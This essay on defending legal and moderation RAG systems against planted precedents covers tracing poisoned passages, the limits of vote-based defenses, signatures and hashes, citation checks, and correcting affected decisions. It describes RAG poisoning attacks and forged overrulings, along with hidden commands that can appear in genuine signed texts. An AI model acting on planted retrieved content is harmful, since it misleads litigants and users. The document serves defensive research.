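When someone notices a wrong answer, the operator needs to know which text caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a system that finds this text by removing parts of the input and rerunning the model. The system keeps a record of every prompt, including the retrieved passages. After a complaint, it first looks for the words of the wrong answer in the passages and hides them. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the system hides whole passages one at a time to see which one matters most. It then does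 the same with the sentences and phrases in that passage, and finally shortens the phrase by repeatedly cutting it in half.

In Cui and Liu's example, a system wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage names Canberra as the capital, another states that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third states that Sydney is the capital. Hiding the third passage weakens the error most, and further tests narrow the cause to a few words in one of its sentences.

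Cui and Liu tested the method on five attacks and six models. They scored it by F1 over individual characters, which is highest when the method marks all of the planted claim and nothing else. The average across models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. Between 0% and 23% of the characters the method marked were not part of the planted claim. Earlier tracing methods that Cui and Liu adapted to mark short passages scored between 0.25 and 0.82.

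These scores cover only incidents in which the model repeated a planted answer. GPT-5-mini seldom did, because it declined to answer 88% to 97% of the attacked questions. Some of the method's accuracy may also come from searching for the words in the answer. That works for "Sydney," but the answer to a legal question may be "allowed," which could appear in every retrieved case. The method would then have to rely mostly on its slower search, which works by hiding passages.

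The method finds the passage an answer depends on, but that passage may be genuine, since hiding a real controlling precedent would also change the answer. A person still has to check whether the passage is authentic, and nobody will start the search unless the wrong answer looks suspicious.

### When one precedent should outweigh the rest

Suppose a search returns five older decisions that apply one rule and a recent supreme court decision that replaces it. RobustRAG processes each decision separately. The older ones look valid because they predate the change, so the old rule wins 5–1. Where RobustRAG's guarantee holds, no single text can change the answer, whatever it contains, so a genuine overruling can't change it either.

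TrustRAG can fail on the same six decisions in two ways. Courts often repeat a settled legal test in nearly the same words, so the five older decisions may form the kind of tight group that TrustRAG discards. The model may then reject the new decision because it contradicts what the model learned in training. A filter that instead removes the most unusual text might discard the new decision immediately.

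If ten genuine decisions split 5–5 through honest disagreement, the lead is zero and RobustRAG can't guarantee anything, so one planted case could decide the outcome. In many disputes, though, the split exists only because the search ignored jurisdiction. In those disputes, taking account of authority makes the vote both more accurate and harder to poison. If all five decisions from the relevant jurisdiction agree, and the system searches only that jurisdiction for the five nearest cases, the vote is 5–0. Two planted cases would reduce it to 3–2, and it would take three to reverse it.

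Court rank can also be added to the vote by giving higher courts more weight. Let S_1 and S_2 be the total weights of the honest decisions on each side that the search still returns, and let w be the greatest weight that a planted text can claim. The guarantee then becomes

S_1 − S_2 > k' × w

Suppose a supreme court decision counts for ten and a trial court decision for one. The new rule now beats the five older decisions 10–5, as it should. But if a planted text can pass as a supreme court decision, w is ten and one such text reverses the result. If the system checks supreme court decisions against the court's own records, a planted text can pass only as a trial court decision, so w is one. The result then withstands four planted texts, as long as the search still returns the genuine supreme court decision.

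Weights are only an approximation, since no number of trial court decisions can overrule a supreme court. A stricter method would find the highest court in the jurisdiction that has decided the point and count votes only among the decisions that court has not since overruled. Often only one decision would remain. With no other votes to outweigh it if it were planted, the method's safety would depend entirely on proof that the decision is genuine.

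Xiang and colleagues don't use dates or search rankings as evidence because attackers can manipulate them. This is right for a date that appears only in the text, since an attacker can write the text. But a court's register or a citator can supply a precedent's date, rank and current status from outside the text, much as the list of official files did for the building guidance.

### Which defenses still work

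Reading texts separately is still useful when the system has verified information of this kind. The system can mark overruled decisions before the model reads them and exclude them from the vote. Unlike in ordinary RAG, a planted case that falsely reports an overruling can't influence how the model reads the other cases.

Little of TrustRAG would remain useful. The system could search for tight groups only in unverified material, leaving out verified decisions. Comparing retrieved texts with the model's own knowledge would help mainly with claims about older, well-known law, for example when a text reverses the holding of a famous case.

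RevPRAG's success depends on whether it can tell a forged overruling from a real one, which researchers could test by adding genuine changes in the law to its examples of correct answers. Tracing needs no changes because it doesn't assume which side is right, and the person who checks the passage can consider its court and date. Wording checks don't penalize minority views as such, but they are weak against fluent forgeries.

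Moral cases have no supreme court, and a newer judgment isn't automatically better than an older one. Whether majority voting suits them depends on what the system is for. It suits a tool that applies a forum's own standards, because the tool should follow the forum's usual judgments, and one planted or eccentric case shouldn't change the result. Voting is less suitable for a collection meant to help an AI model act well, because the majority can be wrong. A lone dissent may rest on a harm that the others overlooked, but it still counts as only one vote, however good its reasons are.

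Designers could keep the protection a vote provides without presenting its result as the right answer. If the vote splits 6–4, the system could report the disagreement and show the strongest reasons on each side. An attacker could still plant a bad argument, but the reader would see it next to the opposing arguments.

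## Controlling what enters the collection and correcting it afterwards

The best time to check whether a precedent is genuine is before it enters the store. Suppose an Illinois appellate court rules that a tenant may deduct the cost of an urgent repair from the rent, and a legal aid group wants its research tool to use the decision. The group has to establish where the text came from, review it, index it and track later changes in its legal status. If the decision turns out to be false, the group also has to repair the damage. Each step stops only some attacks.

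### Submission

The group is safest if it never accepts anyone's copy of a decision. A user may suggest a case, but the software takes only the citation and fetches the text from the court's own website. This keeps out invented opinions, like those the lawyers in *Mata* submitted, and real opinions with altered holdings. Many US federal decisions are on GovInfo, a free government site, and the U.S. Courts' *United States Courts Opinions Collection on GovInfo* (2026) explains how to search it by case number, name or words from the opinion.

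Fetching works best when the court itself gives each decision an identifier. Illinois combines the year, the court and the docket number, so *Glorioso v. Sun-Times Media Holdings*, a defamation decision from November 2024, has the identifier 2024 IL 130137. The European Case-Law Identifier lists the country, court, year and a unique number, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case names and citations*. Every decision of the EU's own courts since 1954 has one.

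A case identifier doesn't prove that the case exists, because anyone can make up a plausible identifier. In a California dispute over a dog, Leslie Munoz's lawyer cited a case called *Marriage of Twigg*. When the other side objected that it didn't exist, the lawyer replied with two more citations and an exact date of decision. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Joan Pablo Torres Campos v. Leslie Ann Munoz* (2026), these were fictitious too, and the original citation leads to a criminal case with a different name. The software therefore has to follow the identifier to an official text and compare the case names.

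Failing to find a decision in an official database doesn't prove that it is fake. The National Archives' *About Find Case Law* warns that the official British service, which covers England and Wales from 2001, is not a complete record. The European e-Justice Portal notes that some EU countries have not adopted the European identifier and that its index typically updates once a day. If the software can't find a decision, it should hold the decision for a person to check instead of labeling it a fake.

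### Proving where the text came from

A hash function turns a text into a short string that changes if anyone alters a character. *National Archives Find Case Law*, a guide for programmers, describes a hash that the service publishes for each judgment, calculated after removing the spaces. The legal aid group could detect later edits to its own copy by comparing the copy's hash with the published one, but that wouldn't help against someone who could change both the judgment and the hash on the official site. To catch that, the group should keep the hash it received on the day it admitted the case.

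A digital signature adds proof of who issued the text. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. It uses the private key to produce a signature σ from the hash, and anyone can use the public key to test a copy d′:

σ = Sign(private key, H(d))

accept d′ if Verify(public key, H(d′), σ) = true

The test fails if the copy differs from what the publisher signed, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

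The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which runs GovInfo, signs its PDF files in this way. Under the policy in GPO (2020), it also uses checksums, which are hashes for detecting changes, and records each document's chain of custody. In-Plant Impressions, a printing trade publication, reports that the federal courts' administrative office sends opinions by secure transfer to GPO, which then signs them. The signature therefore shows that GPO published the file, but if someone altered an opinion inside the court before the transfer, GPO would sign the altered version.

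### Which courts authenticate their decisions

Few US state courts provide this kind of proof. Martin (2025), in *Open and Timely Public Access to Final, Citable U.S. Case Law*, surveys their progress over thirty years. Illinois has authenticated its online opinions since 2016, and Arkansas does so without a law requiring it. By the end of 2024, 22 states had adopted a model law on authenticating and preserving official electronic texts, but only eight had applied it to judicial opinions. Of those eight, only Illinois publishes its opinions exclusively in electronic form, the situation the law was written for. Huffman (2013), in *UELMA*, explains that the drafters left case law optional partly because a legislature that told courts how to publish their decisions might violate the separation of powers.

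Official identifiers are more common. In over twenty US states, decisions on a public site carry everything a lawyer needs to cite them in that state's courts. Australia, Canada and Britain have gone further. Martin blames the slow progress in the United States on opposition from the dominant legal publisher, the lack of a uniform format and judges' attachment to familiar citations. North Carolina's highest court gave up its new system after two years, reportedly because numbering the paragraphs was too much work.

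At least 27 state high courts still treat the version in books published by Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, as the official text of their opinions. Competitors, including Lexis, have to license that material or extract it from the books. Matching text on Westlaw and Lexis may therefore come from a single source, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Authentication can also make an error harder to challenge. Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022) reproduces a provision under which an authenticated text is presumed to be an accurate copy unless a challenger proves otherwise. This rule is sensible for ordinary disputes about copies, but it would favor an attacker who got a false text signed.

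### A genuine order can still rest on invented cases

A valid digital signature proves where a text came from but doesn't prove that the text is correct. The Georgia judge who denied Hannah Payne a new trial did issue the order containing the false citations, so a signature on it would have been valid. Store operators who accept any text with a valid signature would make the same mistake as Munoz's lawyer. After the false case appeared in the trial court's order, the lawyer admitted, he assumed that citations in the official record "had already been vetted and could be relied upon as accurate."

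An insider with signing authority can also deliberately sign a bad decision. Requiring a second person's signature stops one insider from acting alone, though two honest people may still sign an order without checking the cases it cites. Similarly, a platform moderator's signature on a past decision can show who made it, but the user's account of what happened remains unverified, and the store should label that account as unverified.

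Courts have therefore tried to stop false authorities before a judge relies on them. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida required lawyers and people representing themselves to vouch, when they sign a court filing, that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." The requirement took effect on June 15, 2026. A court may penalize violations, including by dismissing the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

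The rule's text doesn't mention AI, so it covers a deliberate forgery as well as a chatbot's mistake. It replaced a patchwork of local orders, and Florida courts may no longer require filers to disclose their use of AI. The new promise about authorities also seems stricter than the rule's older promise that the document has good grounds. Signers make the older promise only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the new one has no such qualification. It is less clear whether attributing an invented holding to a real case counts as failing to cite it "accurately."

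Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers in Connecticut must independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, or risk losing the case. Because this wording refers to generative AI, it would seem not to cover someone who invented a precedent by hand, though general rules against deceiving a court would still apply.

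Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. Under this schedule, a lawyer who had cited 15 invented cases paid $10,000. These fines discourage careless bulk use of AI. They would hardly deter someone who planted a single false case in a dispute worth millions, although a court that recognized the fraud could punish it more severely.

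### Checking citations automatically

All these rules rely on the person with an interest in the outcome, which an automatic check at the court's filing portal would avoid. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* proposes such a check for India, where district judges have a median workload of 4,270 cases a year, or about 17 a day over 250 working days. The software would look up each cited case in a legal database, then search the judgment for the quoted paragraph. If a filing failed the check, the software would show the judge a warning before the hearing but wouldn't reject the filing.

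The Mumbai insolvency ruling shows why both checks matter. Looking up the citations would have exposed most of its false authorities, but only a search for the quoted paragraphs would have revealed the problem with the two correctly cited cases. Neither check needs a language model. But a text search can't show whether a genuine passage supports the argument, and it can't verify paraphrased holdings because they have no quoted wording to match.

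The proposal includes no accuracy figures, and there appears to be no independent test of a checker built into a court's filing system. The closest evidence is the benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in which GPT-5 found most of the planted errors but more than half of its warnings were false. A judge with 17 cases a day could soon learn to ignore them. Simple searches for names and quotations should produce fewer false alarms if the database is complete.

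### Review before admission

The legal aid group can run the same checks on the authorities that the tenant decision cites. This would catch an order like Payne's before it became a precedent in the store. A person also needs to check the case's details, because a mistake in the court's name could give a minor ruling the authority of a major one. In Britain, courts send judgments to the National Archives as Word files, according to the archive's *Find Case Law reflecting on our first year of publishing judgments*. Software then identifies the court, date, parties and judges, and *The Find Case Law API* notes that legal editors validate the result.

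A consistency check compares the new case with settled ones. If the store records the factors in each case, software can apply Horty's rule and flag a new decision in which a tenant won despite having a weaker position than tenants who lost. This can expose a planted case that contradicts many genuine ones, but it will miss one on a subject the store doesn't yet cover.

The check also flags every genuine change in the law. Suppose the five older decisions in the store all refused to let tenants deduct repair costs, and a new decision allows it. If the software automatically rejects the new decision as inconsistent, it will also reject the next one that follows the new rule, because the store still contains only the old decisions. The store could then remain out of date indefinitely, because each rejected case would look like another error.

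An attacker could also use the check to get genuine cases flagged. If a planted case on a rare issue arrived first, the software would treat it as settled law and flag the first genuine case that contradicted it. The check should therefore flag both cases in a conflicting pair, whichever came first.

Courts sometimes want a conflict to remain visible. In November 2025, the Supreme Court of California agreed to review an appeal ruling in *Camarillo Sanitary District v. State Water Resources Control Board*. The court's *Supreme Court Minutes* (2025) allow lawyers to keep citing the ruling in the meantime to show that authorities conflict, which lets trial judges choose which side to follow. A store that removed the ruling as inconsistent would hide that choice.

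A better approach is to admit a conflicting decision once its origin is proven, and to show the conflict to anyone who retrieves it. Reviewers can then concentrate on conflicting cases of uncertain origin. Even this smaller workload could overwhelm a moderation team after a policy change. The four exemptions in Xiaohongshu's test changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts, so new decisions would conflict with old ones until moderators had relabeled the old posts.

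### Indexing

Proof of origin is easy to lose when software prepares a document for searching. A PDF's signature covers the file, but a retrieval system stores chunks of text extracted from the file. Even saving a new copy can remove the signature. GPO tells users that printing a signed document to PDF produces a file that still displays the seal of authenticity but is no longer signed. A language model therefore cannot use the seal, or the word "authenticated," to determine whether the text is genuine.

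The software should therefore verify the original file, extract the text, and record a hash of each chunk with the decision's identifier. If it recalculates the hash before passing a chunk to the model, it can detect an edit made in the database. The record should also cover the embedding, because an insider could leave the text alone and change the embedding so that the search no longer finds the chunk. In a graph-based store, these checks have to come before the indexing model reads the document. The building-guidance experiment showed this when false claims bypassed an otherwise effective provenance filter.

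Hashes and signatures do not protect against instructions that are part of the genuine text. For example, a judgment that punishes a lawyer for hidden commands may quote those commands, and they would then enter the store in a properly signed document.

### When a genuine decision loses its authority

The tenant decision may change soon after the group admits it. Illinois Courts' *A Caution on Court Opinions* explains that a newly posted opinion is a "slip" opinion, which is not yet final. The parties have 21 days to ask for a rehearing, which may lead to a new or modified opinion, and the court can also make changes on its own initiative. If the group never returned to the court's site, it could keep using a superseded version whose signature is still valid.

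A higher court may later overrule a decision or withdraw it from publication, and little of the text may remain. For example, Justia's page for *People v. Munoz*, an old California case, has only notes that three opinions are omitted. One note mentions a deletion that the state's supreme court ordered in 1986.

A signature made on the day of the decision can't reveal any of this, so the group also needs a citator. Checking each case against one when a user retrieves it would block a planted text that falsely reports an overruling, and would catch a real overruling that the store had missed. But citators are not exhaustive. UNC Law Library found that Lexis's and Westlaw's disagree on how many decisions have cited *Mata*. The services may cover different decisions, but a missing entry could hide an overruling.

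The group should record every change of status in an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Each entry e_i gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ⊕ e_i)

If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An insider with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the organization should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. The log then makes it possible to detect backdated decisions and secret changes to old labels. It can't prevent an authorized person from adding a false entry, but it shows whose account added it if staff have separate accounts.

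### Should a fabricated authority always lead to reversal?

James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that California should always undo a decision found to have relied on an invented case, without asking whether the case made a difference. He reasons that appeal judges can't review a decision that rests on cases that don't exist. The "tipsy coachman" is American lawyers' nickname for the principle that a correct result may stand even if the judge reached it for the wrong reason, like a drunk coachman who still gets the passengers home.

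The Supreme Court of India adopted an even broader rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. It declared that a decision influenced directly or indirectly by fake precedents is no decision at all, and that courts should set it aside if even "an iota" of such material entered the process. The judges based this rule on the integrity of the courts, so it would apply even if the result were right.

The opposing principle, that an appeal court will not disturb a correct ruling "merely because given for a wrong reason," is old and well established. A California court stated it in 2018, in a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company. Under the alternative approach in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the bank, which denied citing any of the fake cases, lost a ruling it had won almost two years earlier and had to start again before the tribunal.

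The older principle is more convincing when a dispute is about what a contract clause means, because appeal judges can work out the answer themselves and sending the case back may only delay the same result. It is less convincing when the law gives the trial judge discretion, because there may be no single correct answer. In the dog dispute, the appeal court accepted that the judge might have reached the same result under genuine law, but observed that the false authorities may have affected how much weight the judge gave to the parties' emotional well-being. If they did, finding genuine authorities to support the same result would not remove that influence.

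Automatic reversal would also give attackers a new opportunity, because a party that expected to lose could slip a false case into a draft order and reveal it after the judge signed. The California court held that Joan Pablo Torres Campos had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order, a rule meant partly to deter such gamesmanship. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), the court separately fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 and reported the lawyer to the state bar.

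A judgment can sometimes stand even after hallucinated citations are found. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal court sanctioned a lawyer for hallucinated citations in two briefs but upheld the judgment, because the lawyer's side had lost anyway and its arguments had no merit.

Georgia's highest court took a middle course in Payne's case by requiring a new order without the false citations. Berman notes that the state's Court of Appeals has since cited this remedy. Issuing a new order is quicker than holding a new hearing, but a judge who has already decided may look for real cases that support the same result. For discretionary decisions, a new hearing before a different judge would be more convincing, as long as the party responsible for the false case can't use the hearing to escape a loss.

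### Finding and reopening the affected decisions

The operator of an automated system can often find out what a decision would have been without the false case, whereas appeal judges can only guess. To do this, the operator needs a record, for each decision, of the precedents the system retrieved, the version of each, which of them counted, and the model and settings used. Once someone identifies a false case, the operator lists the decisions that used it and reruns them without it, starting with the oldest. If an outcome changes, the operator corrects it and adds every later decision that relied on it to the list. If the outcome stays the same, the operator does not need to add the decisions that relied on it.

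The forum with the planted advertisement shows why the order matters. After deleting the planted case at point 10, moderators would get these results:

| Affected post | Original vote (remove–keep) | Vote when rerun in order |
|---|---|---|
| At point 9 | 0–1, keep | No votes, so a moderator decides to remove it |
| At point 8 | 1–2, keep | 2–0, remove |
| At point 7 | 2–3, keep | 4–0, remove |
| At point 7 again | 2–4, keep | 5–0, remove |
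| At point 6 | 3–4, keep | 7–0, remove |

One human decision is enough to correct all five. If moderators had started with the first post at point 7, the two uncorrected decisions at points 8 and 9 would have produced a 2–2 tie. Rerunning the decisions also preserves those that were sound even though the system retrieved the false case. Deleting everything derived from that case would remove them.

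Rerunning a decision is less exact when a language model weighs the precedents, because its answer may vary between runs. The operator would have to run each decision many times with and without the false precedent, using the original version of the model. If that version is no longer available, a different answer might be due to the new model rather than the removal of the precedent.

Correcting the store doesn't help people whose cases were already decided wrongly, so the operator also has to notify them, offer a new decision and prevent further harm while they wait. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India ordered both sides to leave matters as they were and asked the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. The operator should keep the false case in a separate archive with a warning attached, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened and the software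 can recognize the text if someone submits it again.

Courts have no record of everything a judge read before deciding, so the closest they can come is to search later decisions for the false case's name and citation. That search would miss a decision in which the judge took the invented rule from an earlier order and repeated it without naming the false case.
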